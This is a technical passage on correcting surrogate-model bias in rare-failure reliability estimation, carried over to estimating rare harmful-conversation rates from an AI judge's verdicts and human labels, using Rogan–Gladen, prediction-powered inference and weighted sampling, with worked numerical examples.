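The number of real runs needed depends heavily on the surrogate's error, e. Suppose the margin follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, the failure probability is 0.0001, and the engineer wants ε to be a tenth of that. If e is 0.001, γ must be about 0.32, and about 300 of every million inputs drawn fall in the band and need a real run. If e is 0.01, γ must be about 3.2, and about 290,000 need one. These figures come from a worst-case guarantee. A narrower band would often be enough, but the engineer has no proof of that in advance.

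An iterative version avoids choosing γ. The engineer sorts the inputs by how close their predicted margins are to zero, runs the real simulation on the closest batch, replaces the surrogate's predictions with the results, then repeats with the next batch. The procedure stops when a batch barely changes the estimate. If it went through every input, it would become plain Monte Carlo and the surrogate's bias would disappear. Stopping early misses failures among the inputs that the surrogate confidently predicts are safe, because those inputs come last.

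Gaymann and colleagues save more runs by replacing most of the real runs inside the band with a local surrogate. In a one-variable test with a true failure probability of 14.62%, a surrogate trained on five runs gave 13.63%. Six more runs in the band brought the estimate to 14.39%. The remaining error came from a band too narrow to contain the whole boundary, and doubling the starting width removed it without extra runs. In a two-variable test, adding 17 runs to the first 40 reduced the error from 3.5% to 0.4%.

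They also compared their local surrogate with Li and Xiu's hybrid method on the two-variable problem, allowing each 17 runs in the band. The true value was 2.54%. Over 100 repetitions, the local surrogate averaged 2.55% with a standard deviation of 0.02 percentage points, and the hybrid method averaged 2.68% with a standard deviation of 0.28 points. The comparison put the hybrid method at a disadvantage because its sampling stopped once 17 inputs had landed in the band, after only about 7,300 draws, while the local surrogate's estimate used 10 million. Sampling error from 7,300 draws would by itself produce a standard deviation of about 0.18 points. Still, with 10 million draws, the hybrid method would have needed more than 23,000 runs to simulate every input in the band.

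### Active learning without a correction

Local surrogates and the kriging procedure in the previous section are both forms of active learning, in which the surrogate is used to choose its own training points. This usually shrinks the bias, but the estimate still relies on the surrogate to classify failures, so the bias is not guaranteed to reach zero. Bousquet (2024), in *Computing conservative probabilities of rare events with surrogates*, concludes that most surrogate methods, including adaptive ones, still lack the guarantees needed to certify critical systems such as nuclear plants and aircraft.

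Theorems often show that an estimate converges to the truth as the number of runs grows without limit. Bousquet considers this too weak, because an engineer with a computationally demanding simulation can't make nearly enough runs. A regulator would need a statement that holds for the number of runs actually made, such as an upper bound on the failure probability that is at most about ten times the true value. One kriging method that conservatively encloses the failure region took about 200 runs on an industrial problem with only two variables, and its guarantee still holds only if the kriging assumptions are right.

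Dubourg and colleagues use active learning too, but only to reduce the number of simulation runs the correction needs. They draw about 10,000 inputs from the current proposal, group them into clusters, run the real simulation at the cluster centres and retrain the surrogate. To decide when to stop, they leave out one training run at a time, retrain on the rest, and compare the left-out run's verdict with the score the retrained surrogate gives it. This gives a rough estimate of the correction factor without any new runs. Once the estimate is near 1 and they have at least 30 runs, they stop training and draw the correction sample. The surrogate's remaining errors then add to the variance of the final estimate but don't bias it.

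### Control variates

Engineers can also rearrange the bias identity from the previous section into a correction that adds instead of multiplying:

truth = surrogate's estimate + P(missed) − P(wrongly failed)

Engineers calculate the surrogate's estimate from a very large sample. They then run both the surrogate and the real simulation on a smaller sample, scoring +1 for each failure the surrogate misses, −1 for each case it wrongly marks as a failure, and 0 when the two agree. The average score estimates the correction, which they add to the surrogate's estimate. This is a simple use of a control variate, a quantity that is quick to compute and correlated with the slower one, so it can cancel part of the slower one's random variation. The result is unbiased for any surrogate that stays fixed while the engineers draw the sample.

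If the smaller sample comes from the natural distribution, its precision depends on how often the surrogate and the simulation disagree. A surrogate that disagrees a tenth as often as the system fails reduces the number of runs needed from, for example, a million to about 100,000. The mast surrogate in the previous section disagreed with the simulation exactly as often as the mast fell, so correcting it this way would take about as many runs as counting falls without a surrogate.

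Chakroborty, Dhulipala and Shields (2024), in *Covariance-Free Bi-Fidelity Control Variates Importance Sampling for Rare Event Reliability Analysis*, therefore treat control variates as a supplement to importance sampling. In the usual method, the engineer also scales the surrogate's contribution by a constant. The best constant depends on how closely the surrogate's verdicts follow the real ones, and a small pilot study cannot measure this because it will probably contain no failures. They get around the problem with a ratio:

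estimate = surrogate's failure probability × (weighted real failures ÷ weighted predicted failures)

Both counts come from the same importance sample. The proposal needs only the surrogate's predicted margin, so it works with models that give no standard deviation. The ratio of the two counts has some bias because both are random, but the bias disappears as the sample grows.

They also work out when control variates help. For rare failures and plain random draws, the ratio has a lower variance than plain Monte Carlo if the surrogate catches at least half of the true failures, or in other words if its sensitivity is at least 0.5. Under their assumptions,

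variance relative to plain Monte Carlo ≈ 1 + (true probability ÷ surrogate's probability) × (1 − 2 × sensitivity)

A surrogate that has a sensitivity of 0.9 and predicts twice as many failures as really occur gives 0.6, a reduction of only 40%. Large reductions have to come from sampling the failure region more often.

Their proposal has the same weakness as the kriging score. It is positive everywhere in theory, but practically zero far from the failures the surrogate predicts. Chakroborty and colleagues therefore require that the surrogate predict either failure or a margin close to zero wherever the real system fails. They suggest estimating the sensitivity from the same sample. That estimate also leaves out any failure region the sample never reaches, so a high estimate does not prove that the surrogate predicts every way the system can fail.

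### Surrogate-guided sampling in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods try to keep the proposal from shrinking to almost nothing where the surrogate is wrong. Cheng and Doostan (2025), in *Langevin Bi-fidelity Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, squeeze the surrogate's margin into the range from −1 to 1 before using it. Their proposal is proportional to

f(x) × exp(−ℓ × tanh(predicted margin))

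where tanh does the squeezing and ℓ sets how strongly the proposal favours predicted failures. With ℓ = 5, it favours the most confidently predicted failure over the most confidently predicted safe input by a factor of about 22,000. That is a strong preference, but a kriging score can differ by a factor of 10²³ between the two.

Cheng and Doostan derive an upper bound on the variance that still grows quickly with missed failures, because it multiplies their probability by e^ℓ − 1, or about 147 when ℓ = 5. A smaller ℓ reduces this factor but uses more runs on safe inputs. They sample from the proposal with a random walk that follows the surrogate's slope. This method suits problems with many variables, and they tested it with up to 1,000. The estimate is unbiased in theory, but they acknowledge that it will be biased if the walk misses part of the proposal, and they suggest starting several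 walks from different places. Their experiments mainly cover failure probabilities between 1% and 5%, for which plain Monte Carlo needs only about 2,000 to 10,000 runs to reach a relative error of 10%.

Renganathan and Booth study rarer failures and use two safeguards. They raise the kriging score to the power 0.97, and they draw some inputs from the natural distribution, reducing that share as the surrogate improves. The exponent alone makes little difference, since a failure with a score of one in a million would get a weight of about 660,000 instead of a million. The draws from the natural distribution do much more, because they cap the weights and test some inputs that the surrogate predicts are safe.

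The first test has two variables and four separate failure regions. The five starting runs missed three of the regions, but the method had found all four by the 45th run. The estimate settled after about 100 runs when the true failure probability was 0.00199, and after about 200 when it was 0.000091. The method took about 75 runs on a model of a loaded beam with a failure probability of 0.00035, and fewer than 100 on a rotating shaft with a failure probability of 0.0000047. Plain Monte Carlo would need about 21 million runs on the shaft for a relative error of 10%.

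They estimate the failure probability by adding the weighted failures the surrogate predicts to a weighted count of its mistakes, as in the control-variate formula. They also tried importance sampling without the surrogate term. This method is unbiased in theory, but its estimates were consistently too low on the four-region problem, as were those from the studies that saw no ice fall.

Renganathan and Booth also describe their combined estimator as unbiased, but their proof treats the surrogate as fixed, while their method trains the surrogate on the same runs it uses to count mistakes. Because kriging makes no mistakes on its training runs, only runs added since the last retraining can change the estimate, and there are at most five of these in the tests. The good results therefore probably come more from an accurate surrogate than from the correction. To correct an inaccurate surrogate,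 an engineer needs runs that it wasn't trained on.

### What "double loop" means

Reliability engineers use "double loop" for several calculations in which one repeated procedure runs inside another, so readers cannot tell from the name whether a method removes surrogate bias.

One use is for structures that change over time, such as a corroding bridge. The bridge fails if its margin reaches zero at any moment in its service life, so the engineer must search over time as well as over loads and materials. Li, Lu and Feng (2023), in *A double-loop Kriging model algorithm combined with importance sampling for time-dependent reliability*, choose training runs adaptively in two nested loops. The inner loop looks for the moment when the margin is lowest for a given set of inputs, and the outer loop learns which inputs lead to failure. Nesting the loops does not correct errors in either surrogate,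 so if the inner loop misses the worst moment, it overestimates the lowest margin and the outer loop may count a failure as safe.

Another use concerns uncertain input distributions. An engineer may know the type of curve that wind speeds follow but not its average. An outer loop tries different averages, and an inner loop calculates the failure probability for each, which gives a range of probabilities. Bousquet notes that calculating this range poses the same computational difficulties as calculating a single probability, and usually needs surrogates or variance reduction too. If the inner loop counts failures on an uncorrected surrogate, every probability in the range can be biased.

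A third kind of nested calculation measures how much uncertainty the surrogate adds to the failure probability. Kriging describes a family of performance functions that would fit the training runs. Each pass of the outer loop draws one of these functions, and the inner loop calculates the failure probability as if that function were the true one. The spread of the resulting probabilities measures the uncertainty.

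The average of those results is E[π], the same quantity that Dubourg and colleagues multiply by their correction factor. For the shell roof, the loop's results would therefore have averaged about 0.000206, whereas the corrected estimate was 0.000132. More repetitions would estimate 0.000206 more precisely but would not bring it closer to the true value, because the loop never runs the real simulation on a new input. Nesting alone does not remove surrogate bias, but an engineer can remove it from any of these calculations by adding a correction based on new runs of the real simulation.

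Li, Lyu and Chen (2025), in *Meta-model-based double importance sampling method for extremely small failure probability estimation*, extend the method of Dubourg and colleagues, known as Meta-IS, by adding a second round of importance sampling to estimate E[π]. They call their version Meta-IS2. Estimating E[π] needs only surrogate predictions, but it needs a great many of them when failures are very rare. If the failure probability is one in a billion, estimating E[π] to within 1.4% by plain sampling takes about five trillion predictions, or nearly two months at a million a second. They report that Meta-IS2 is at least as efficient as Meta-IS at equal accuracy, and much more efficient when failures are extremely rare. The second round reduces the computation needed to estimate E[π], while the correction factor, which is estimated from real runs, still removes the surrogate's bias.

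## The same correction with a judge's score and human labels

The engineers' correction factor can be used in AI evaluation by replacing the surrogate's score with the judge's score and the real simulation with a human label. In the earlier example, 1,000 of one million conversations are harmful. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.5%, so it flags 5,895 conversations, 900 of them harmful. The evaluator knows only how many the judge flagged, and wants to recover the true rate of 0.10% from a limited number of human labels.

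### The engineering formula, rewritten

Suppose the judge gives each output a score s between 0 and 1, and a person who reads the output gives it a label y, which is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. The evaluator draws outputs with probability proportional to s and sends them to reviewers. Then

harm rate = (mean judge score) × (average of y/s over the outputs drawn)

The derivation is the same as in engineering, except that a sum over a finite list of outputs replaces the integral. In both cases, the scores can be badly wrong without biasing the result, as long as every harmful output has a score above zero.

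Two steps are easier here than in engineering. Dubourg and colleagues have to estimate both factors by sampling, and the relative error of their product is roughly the square root of the sum of the two squared relative errors. An evaluator with a finite list of outputs can score all of them, which removes the sampling error from the first factor. The evaluator can also draw from the list in proportion to score without a random walk. The resulting estimate applies only to that list. If the million conversations are a sample of a larger stream, chance variation in the number of harmful ones adds a relative error of about 3%.

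### A judge that answers only yes or no

Many judges give a verdict rather than a score. A flagged output then has s = 1 and an unflagged one has s = 0. Drawing in proportion to s means drawing only flagged outputs, y/s is simply the human label, and the correction factor is the share of flagged outputs that people call harmful. That is the judge's precision, and the formula becomes

estimate = flagged rate × precision = sensitivity × harm rate

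In the example, the estimate is 0.5895% × 15.27% = 0.09%. The 4,995 false alarms no longer inflate it, but it omits the 100 missed harms because the coverage condition fails. Labels on flagged outputs contain no information about how many harms the judge missed. With the earlier general-purpose judge, which had a sensitivity of 0.174, this estimate would be less than a fifth of the true rate. A judge that gives scores has the same problem if it rounds small scores down to zero.

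The remedy is to give unflagged outputs some chance of review too. Suppose the evaluator can collect 1,000 labels and picks 500 conversations at random from each group. This is equivalent to raising the score of every unflagged conversation from 0 to about 0.006. The evaluator then weights each label by one divided by its chance of selection, which survey statisticians call inverse-probability weighting. *Evaluating Binary Outcome Classifiers Estimated from Survey Data* (2023) interprets this weight as the number of population members that one sampled member represents. The weighted total is unbiased as long as every member has a nonzero chance of selection.

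| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 5,895 | 994,105 |
| Truly harmful | 900 | 100 |
| Labelled | 500 | 500 |
| Chance of selection | 8.5% | 0.05% |
| Conversations each label represents | 11.8 | 1,988 |
| Harmful labels expected | 76 | 0.05 |

The flagged half of the sample gives a good estimate. About 76 of its 500 conversations are labeled harmful, and each represents 11.8 flagged conversations, so the estimated total is about 900 harmful conversations among those flagged. The relative standard error is √(0.85/76), or 10.5%, and it falls to about 10% because the sample covers a twelfth of all flagged conversations.

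The unflagged half is almost useless. There is about a 95% chance that its 500 labels contain none of the 100 missed harms, in which case the evaluator estimates a total of about 900, 10% too low. In most of the remaining studies, reviewers find one missed harm. That label adds 1,988 to the estimate, bringing it to about 2,900, nearly three times the true total. The average over many studies is 900 + 0.05 × 1,988, or about 1,000, so the method is unbiased, but a single study rarely gives an estimate near 1,000, and then only by luck in the flagged half. The mast's ice failures behaved the same way.

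Finding no missed harms in 500 labels also rules out very little. If a share h of the unflagged conversations is harmful, the chance that all 500 labels are harmless is (1 − h)^500, which drops to 5% when h is about 0.6%. The 95% upper limit is therefore about 6,000 missed harms, which puts the upper limit on total harms at nearly seven times the true figure. Even if the judge had missed 1,000 harms instead of 100, 60% of studies would find none of them. Lowering the upper limit to 1,000 missed harms takes about 3,000 labels, all of them harmless.

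### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Another approach measures the judge's error rates and works backwards from the flagged rate. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for judges. It starts from the flagged-rate equation given earlier:

flagged rate = sensitivity × θ + false positive rate × (1 − θ)

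Collecting the terms that contain the harm rate θ and solving for it gives

θ = (flagged rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

The denominator is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. In the example, (0.5895% − 0.5%) / 0.895 = 0.10%, which is the true rate.

The correction is exact when the evaluator knows both error rates, but in practice the evaluator estimates them from a calibration set. Suppose the set contains 1,000 harmless conversations. On average the judge would flag five of them, but four or six would not be unusual. With four, the estimated false positive rate is 0.4% and the corrected harm rate is 0.21%, twice the true rate. With six or more, which would happen in about 38% of calibration sets this size, the corrected rate is negative.

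A low J magnifies every error in the numerator. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* proposes checking J before trusting a corrected estimate, but that check is not enough for rare harms. This judge has a high J, 0.895, yet the numerator is a small difference between two much larger numbers, and a small error in either one can be larger than that difference.

### Prediction-powered inference

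Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating the two error rates separately. It measures the judge's average error directly and subtracts it:

harm rate = average judge label − average of (judge label − human label)

The first average covers all the traffic, and the second covers a random sample that people have labelled. The estimate is unbiased however poor the judge is. In the example, false positives make up 0.4995% of conversations and missed harms 0.01%, so the average error is 0.4895%. Subtracting that from 0.5895% leaves 0.10%.

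This is the additive control-variate correction from the previous section, with the judge in place of the surrogate and human labels in place of the simulation. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) makes this connection explicitly. Survey statisticians also knew the formula. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which gave the method its name, presents its results as a generalisation of their methods, and *No Free Lunch* (2025) notes that for averages the correction is the same as their "difference estimator".

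It also inherits the weakness of that control variate. When the judge makes more mistakes than there are harmful outputs, the correction is noisier than the quantity it corrects. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, therefore add a weight λ that controls how much the estimate relies on the judge:

estimate = average human label in the sample + λ × (judge's flagged rate in all traffic − judge's flagged rate in the sample)

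With λ = 0, the estimate uses only the human labels, and with λ = 1, it is plain prediction-powered inference. The bracketed term averages to zero over repeated random samples, so any λ fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased and changes only its variance.

Suppose reviewers label 86,000 random conversations. On average, such a sample contains 86 harmful conversations and 507 flagged ones. If it contains 560 flagged ones, it probably also has slightly too many harmful ones. Plain prediction-powered inference subtracts one harmful conversation from the count for each of the 53 extra flags, which removes more than half of the expected 86. That is far too many, because only about 15% of flagged conversations are harmful. Subtracting 0.15 for each extra flag, or about eight in total, is more sensible.

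*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the λ that gives the lowest variance. When the judge has labelled far more outputs than people have, this λ is the judge's precision minus the share of unflagged outputs that are harmful, which here is 0.1527 − 0.0001 = 0.1526. The paper also proves that no other standard estimator has a lower variance in large samples when people label a random sample and the judge gives yes/no verdicts.

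The evaluator also has to estimate λ, and *No Free Lunch* points out that estimating it from the same few labels can increase the variance. In a random sample of 500 conversations, only three are likely to be flagged and probably none is harmful, so there is nothing to estimate λ from.

### How many labels a 10% error takes

Suppose the harm rate is 0.001 and the evaluator wants a relative standard error of 10%, which is a standard error of 0.0001. Assume that the judge has labelled so much traffic that its flagged rate is exact, and that people label only a small fraction of that traffic. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) splits the variance into a part that shrinks with the number of judge labels and a part that shrinks with the number of human labels, and only the human part remains here. In each case, the number of human labels needed is the variance contributed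 by one label divided by 0.0001².

With random labelling and no judge, one label has variance θ(1 − θ) = 0.001 × 0.999 = 0.000999. Dividing this by the target variance of 0.00000001 gives about 100,000 labels.

**Rogan–Gladen.** Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the false positive rate. One harmless label contributes

(1 − θ)² × false positive rate × (1 − false positive rate) / J² = 0.998 × 0.005 × 0.995 / 0.801 = 0.0062

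This gives about 620,000 labelled harmless conversations. Estimating the sensitivity also requires some harmful ones, which brings the total for a random calibration set to about 630,000.

The judge is wrong on 0.5095% of conversations, and its average error is 0.4895%. The variance of the error is 0.005095 − 0.004895² = 0.00507, so plain prediction-powered inference needs about 510,000 labels.

With the best λ, tuned prediction-powered inference reduces the variance of random labelling by a fraction equal to the squared correlation between judge and human labels, which is 0.137. That leaves a variance of 0.000999 × 0.863 = 0.00086, which requires about 86,000 labels.

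The judge therefore reduces the number of labels needed by at most 14%, and Rogan–Gladen needs six times as many labels as a study with no judge. Chen and colleagues prove that plain prediction-powered inference has a lower large-sample variance than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. Rogan–Gladen does so badly because it discards the calibration set's direct information about the harm rate. An evaluator with 630,000 randomly chosen labels could estimate that rate by counting the roughly 630 harmful ones.

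The outcome changes completely when harm is more common. The table gives the labels needed for a 10% relative error with the same judge.

| Method | Harm rate 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labelling, no judge | 100,000 | 9,900 | 900 |
| Rogan–Gladen, random calibration set | 630,000 | 7,300 | 170 |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 510,000 | 5,900 | 140 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 86,000 | 4,200 | 140 |
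| Judge chooses what people label | 15,000 | 1,400 | 130 |

At a harm rate of 10%, every way of using the judge reduces the number of labels needed at least fivefold. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* derives a general condition for when calibrating a judge takes fewer labels than random labelling. For rare harms, the false positive rate must be below roughly J² times the harm rate. This judge meets that condition once the harm rate exceeds about 0.65%. The desired precision cancels out of the comparison, so it doesn't affect whether a judge passes. The paper also includes the cost of running the judge, which makes the condition stricter.

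### Letting the judge choose what people label

The method in the last row of the table uses the judge's verdict to set how many labels each group gets, then uses inverse-probability weights to correct for the uneven selection. It is much closer to importance sampling than either correction formula is, and it is the only method that saves many labels when harm is rare.

In the 0.1% case, the best split gives about 2,600 labels to flagged conversations and 12,000 to unflagged ones. The flagged group contributes a standard error of about 42 harms and the unflagged group about 91, which combine to √(42² + 91²), or about 100. Unflagged conversations get most of the labels because each harm found there represents many unlabeled ones. An evaluator who doesn't know how many harms the judge misses can't calculate this split in advance, but an even split still needs only about 21,000 labels.

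Drawing in proportion to the score, as the engineering formula does, would be far less efficient here. Suppose the scores are perfectly calibrated, so that each conversation's score equals the true share of harm in its group, 0.1527 if flagged and 0.0001 if not. The correction factor is then exactly 1. But only a tenth of the draws are unflagged conversations, and each harm among them counts 1/0.0001, or about 10,000. The previous section's error formula depends on the average of y/s² over the draws. Conversations are drawn in proportion to s and are harmful with probability s, so the scores cancel and the average is 1/θ, or 1,000. The evaluator needs (1,000 − 1)/0.1², or about 100,000 labels, the same as without a judge.

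*Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a better rule, which is to sample in proportion to the square root of the expected squared error. For a yes/no label, that is the square root of the probability of harm. A flagged conversation is about 1,500 times as likely to be harmful as an unflagged one, so its chance of review should be about 39 times as high. The result is nearly the same split as above.

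Even with the best split, the estimate is fragile because reviewers find only 1.2 missed harms on average among 12,000 unflagged conversations, and 30% of studies find none. Those studies give an estimate near 900 and an apparent standard error of about 42. Informative judge scores could help reviewers choose which unflagged conversations to read. If most missed harms had middling scores, reviewers could concentrate on conversations with those scores.

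*Active Statistical Inference* (2024) combines this idea with prediction-powered inference, using the model's predictions where it is confident and human labels where it is uncertain. The estimate stays unbiased even when the confidence is misplaced, but its variance can become very large. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) warns that poor uncertainty scores make such estimates noisy and their intervals wide. If the judge confidently scores a harmful conversation as safe, that conversation has a tiny chance of review and gets a very large weight if it is reviewed. Reserving a fixed share of the labels for randomly chosen conversations limits the weights, as it does in engineering, and Pinterest's sampling floor has the same purpose.

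Evaluators can also pick the cases to label one at a time. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, use a surrogate model to decide which test case to label next, so each case's probability of being chosen can change after every label, and no case can be chosen twice. Simple inverse-probability weights would then bias the estimate, so they use weights that depend on the order of the draws to keep it unbiased.

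### Mistakes in the human labels

All these corrections move the estimate towards the rate at which reviewers would label outputs harmful. If reviewers make mistakes, the corrected rate is

reviewers' sensitivity × θ + reviewers' false positive rate × (1 − θ)

which is the flagged-rate equation with reviewers in place of the judge. Suppose they catch 95% of harmful conversations and wrongly mark one harmless conversation in 1,000. The corrected rate converges to 0.095% + 0.0999%, or about 0.195%. It is nearly double the truth, even though the reviewers are right 99.9% of the time. More labels only make the wrong figure more precise.

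Almost all the error that reviewers' mistakes add to the estimate comes from conversations the judge did not flag. If reviewers read all of these conversations, they would wrongly mark about 994 as harmful and correctly mark 95 of the 100 harms the judge missed. An unflagged conversation that reviewers mark as harmful is therefore about ten times more likely to be a mistake than a real harm. In a sample of 500 unflagged conversations, the chance of at least one such mistake is 39%, and each mistake adds 1,988 to the estimate.

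Harms that both the judge and the reviewers miss have the opposite effect. The corrected rate leaves them out, and the judge's measured sensitivity is higher than its true sensitivity.

Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, correct the reviewers in the same way that reviewers correct the judge. Experts re-examine a random part of the reviewed sample, with known probabilities. The procedure has two nested corrections:

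1. Predict the expert's verdict for each reviewed output from the judge's score and the reviewers' labels. Where an expert has checked the output, add the prediction error divided by the chance of an expert check.
2. Predict the result of step 1 for every output from the judge's score. Where people have reviewed the output, add the prediction error divided by the chance of review.

Suppose reviewers read 15,000 unflagged conversations and mark 16 as harmful, 15 of them by mistake. Each label represents about 66 conversations, so an expert who rejects the 15 mistakes removes about 990 false harms from the estimate. Rereading 16 conversations takes little time, but checking only those would not correct for harms the reviewers missed, so experts also need to check a random share of the rest. Chew and Williams make the same point about sending experts only the cases where two reviewers disagree,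 because reviewers who agree can both be wrong.

The method still needs a standard of truth, which Chew and Williams define as the label that a given expert procedure would assign. They say that treating this label as an objective fact requires a further assumption. Where experts disagree about what counts as harm, the corrected rate depends on which experts the evaluator asks.

### Knowing how the labels were chosen

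To use inverse-probability weights, an evaluator has to know each output's chance of review. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) states this requirement formally as three conditions: the researcher controls the sampling probabilities, every probability is above zero, and selection depends on the true label only through information the researcher has recorded. Random selection by computer meets these conditions, but labels from user complaints do not, because nobody knows how likely a given harmful conversation is to produce a complaint.

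Evaluators can also lose control over which conversations get reviewed after a random draw. Suppose reviewers skip half of the harmful flagged conversations because they are upsetting, and the evaluator replaces each with another random flagged conversation. The measured precision falls from 15.3% to 8.3%, and the estimate of detected harms from 900 to about 490. The weights would still look correct, because they describe how the evaluator selected conversations rather than which ones the reviewers read.

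If the labelled conversations weren't selected at random, their labels alone barely narrow the possible harm rate for the whole set. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* calculates the range of rates compatible with a partly labelled set. If 76 of 1,000 labelled conversations are harmful and nothing is known about the 999,000 unlabelled ones, the harm rate could be anywhere from 0.0076% to 99.9%.

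### Labels from a different population

People often label a calibration set once and use it for months, or build one with plenty of harmful examples. Lee and colleagues show that whether this is safe depends on how the calibration set differs from the traffic. Rogan–Gladen assumes that the judge's sensitivity and false positive rate are the same in both, but allows the harm rate to differ. Prediction-powered inference assumes that the judge's average error is the same in both, and that error depends on the harm rate.

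If half of the calibration set is harmful, the judge's average error is 0.25% − 5% = −4.75%, because missed harms now outnumber false positives. Subtracting this from the flagged rate of 0.5895% gives a harm rate of 5.3%, which is 53 times too high. Rogan–Gladen would still give 0.10% on average, because the composition of the calibration set does not affect the two error rates.

Suppose the calibration set was a random sample of the original traffic, but the traffic has since changed. The next table shows what each method gives on average with the old labels. In one case, the harm rate has risen to 0.5% and the judge's error rates are unchanged. In the other, the harm rate is unchanged, but harmless conversations look more suspicious, which has raised the judge's false positive rate from 0.5% to 0.6%.

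| | Harm rate rises | False positive rate rises |
|---|---|---|
| True harm rate | 0.50% | 0.10% |
| Judge's flagged rate | 0.95% | 0.69% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.50% | 0.21% |
| Plain prediction-powered inference | 0.46% | 0.20% |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 0.15% | 0.12% |

Tuned prediction-powered inference needed the fewest labels of the correction formulas, but it misses most of the rise in harm because, with λ at 0.15, its estimate is mainly the harm rate in the old labels. It does well for the same reason in the second column, where the harm rate is unchanged. Rogan–Gladen matches the rise exactly, but a small change in the judge's behaviour also doubles its estimate of the harm rate.

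An evaluator who wants to track a harm rate over time therefore has to know whether the judge's behaviour is stable, and old labels can't show that. As a partial remedy, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, correcting each group, and combining the results. This handles changes in the mix of groups, but not changes within them.

The same difficulty arises when an evaluator calibrates a judge on one model's outputs and uses it on another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* shows that any difference in the judge's error rates between the two models then biases the estimate, magnified by 1/J. With a J of 0.895, a rise of 0.1 percentage points in the false positive rate adds about 0.11 points to the estimated harm rate. With a J of 0.2, it would add about 0.5 points. The paper recommends measuring J separately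 for each model, and treats similar values as necessary but not sufficient for sharing calibration. These measurements require labels for each model, so sharing saves fewer labels.

### Intervals that include calibration error

A confidence interval around a corrected rate has to reflect the uncertainty in the correction as well as in the flagged rate. For Rogan–Gladen, Lee and colleagues use

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × a(1 − a)/m₀ + θ² × b(1 − b)/m₁] / J²

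where p is the flagged rate among n judged outputs, a is the false positive rate measured on m₀ harmless outputs, and b is the sensitivity measured on m₁ harmful ones.

Suppose the judge labels the million conversations and the calibration set contains 10,000 harmless and 200 harmful outputs. The first term alone gives a 95% interval of 0.083% to 0.117%, which is more than seven times too narrow. With the calibration terms included, the interval runs from zero to about 0.26%. Judging more conversations would barely narrow it, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from estimating the false positive rate from only 50 or so false positives in the calibration set.

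The formula also shows where more labels would help. According to *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, the numbers of harmful and harmless calibration cases should be in the ratio θ√(b(1 − b)) to (1 − θ)√(a(1 − a)). For this judge that is about 1 to 235. A calibration set with equal numbers of each would use nearly half its labels to estimate b, which hardly affects the estimated harm rate.

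Evaluators can also get an interval by resampling, which avoids deriving a new formula for each method. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* uses the bootstrap, which treats the data as a miniature population and draws new samples from it:

1. Draw a new calibration set of the same size from the original one, allowing repeats, and recalculate the judge's error rates.
2. Draw a new set of judged outputs in the same way and recalculate the flagged rate.
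3. Calculate the corrected harm rate.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

This double loop is like the one engineers use to measure how much uncertainty a surrogate adds. Here, the outer loop varies the judge's error rates. In both, only the correction inside the loop removes bias.

The resampling has to match how the evaluator collected the data. If two models answered the same prompts, the evaluator should resample prompts and keep each pair of answers together. If the evaluator chose labels one at a time, each choice depends on earlier ones, and ordinary resampling ignores that dependence. Berrada and colleagues still resample the weighted results to estimate the error from a single run, but acknowledge that the procedure has no theoretical guarantee.

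Resampling cannot account for harms that are missing from the sample. If reviewers find nothing harmful among 500 unflagged conversations, every new sample drawn from those 500 also contains nothing harmful. The bootstrap therefore estimates zero missed harms with no uncertainty, whereas the binomial calculation gives an upper limit of about 6,000. Lee and colleagues' interval avoids a zero-width result in the Rogan–Gladen formula by adding one correct and one incorrect verdict for each error rate. When reviewers find no harms in a separately sampled group, an evaluator can report the binomial upper limit alongside the estimate.

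## Experiments that correct judges with human labels

Researchers usually test these corrections on data where every case has a reference label. They hide most of the labels, use the rest to correct the judge's rate, and compare the corrected rate with the one calculated from all the labels. In most experiments, the judge assesses whether an answer is correct or which of two answers is better, rather than whether an output is harmful. Sensitivity is then the share of truly correct or preferred answers that the judge passes, and a false positive is a wrong or losing answer that it passes.

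### Simulated judges

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.3. Each simulated study had 1,000 judged answers and 200 calibration labels, and they ran 10,000 studies at each true accuracy from 0 to 100% in steps of five points. When 5% of answers are correct, this judge passes 33%. Intervals around the share of answers the judge passed almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values where false positives and false negatives nearly cancel. Intervals around the Rogan–Gladen estimate contained it about 95% of the time at every accuracy, which is the intended rate.

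They also tested a rule for dividing the calibration labels. The evaluator labels ten correct and ten incorrect answers, uses them to compare the judge's two error rates, and assigns the remaining labels to whichever kind of answer adds more uncertainty. At a true accuracy of 5%, the rule assigns about 156 of the 200 labels to incorrect answers. By their variance formula, this makes the interval about a sixth shorter than an even split does.

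However, an evaluator learns whether an answer is correct only by labelling it, so finding the other 44 answers, the correct ones, takes about 880 random labels. Simply counting the correct answers among those 880 would give a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, compared with about 6 for the corrected estimate.

A smaller simulation had six categories modelled on the scores reviewers give conference papers. The two rarest, strong reject and strong accept, each held 50 of 1,000 papers. The simulated judge avoided extremes and put about 40 papers in strong reject and 43 in strong accept. After correction with 200 labels, the averages were 54 and 57, so the strong reject count moved closer to the true number but the strong accept count was still about 7 papers off. Judging by the published standard errors, a single corrected count varied by about 12 papers, or a quarter of the true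 number.

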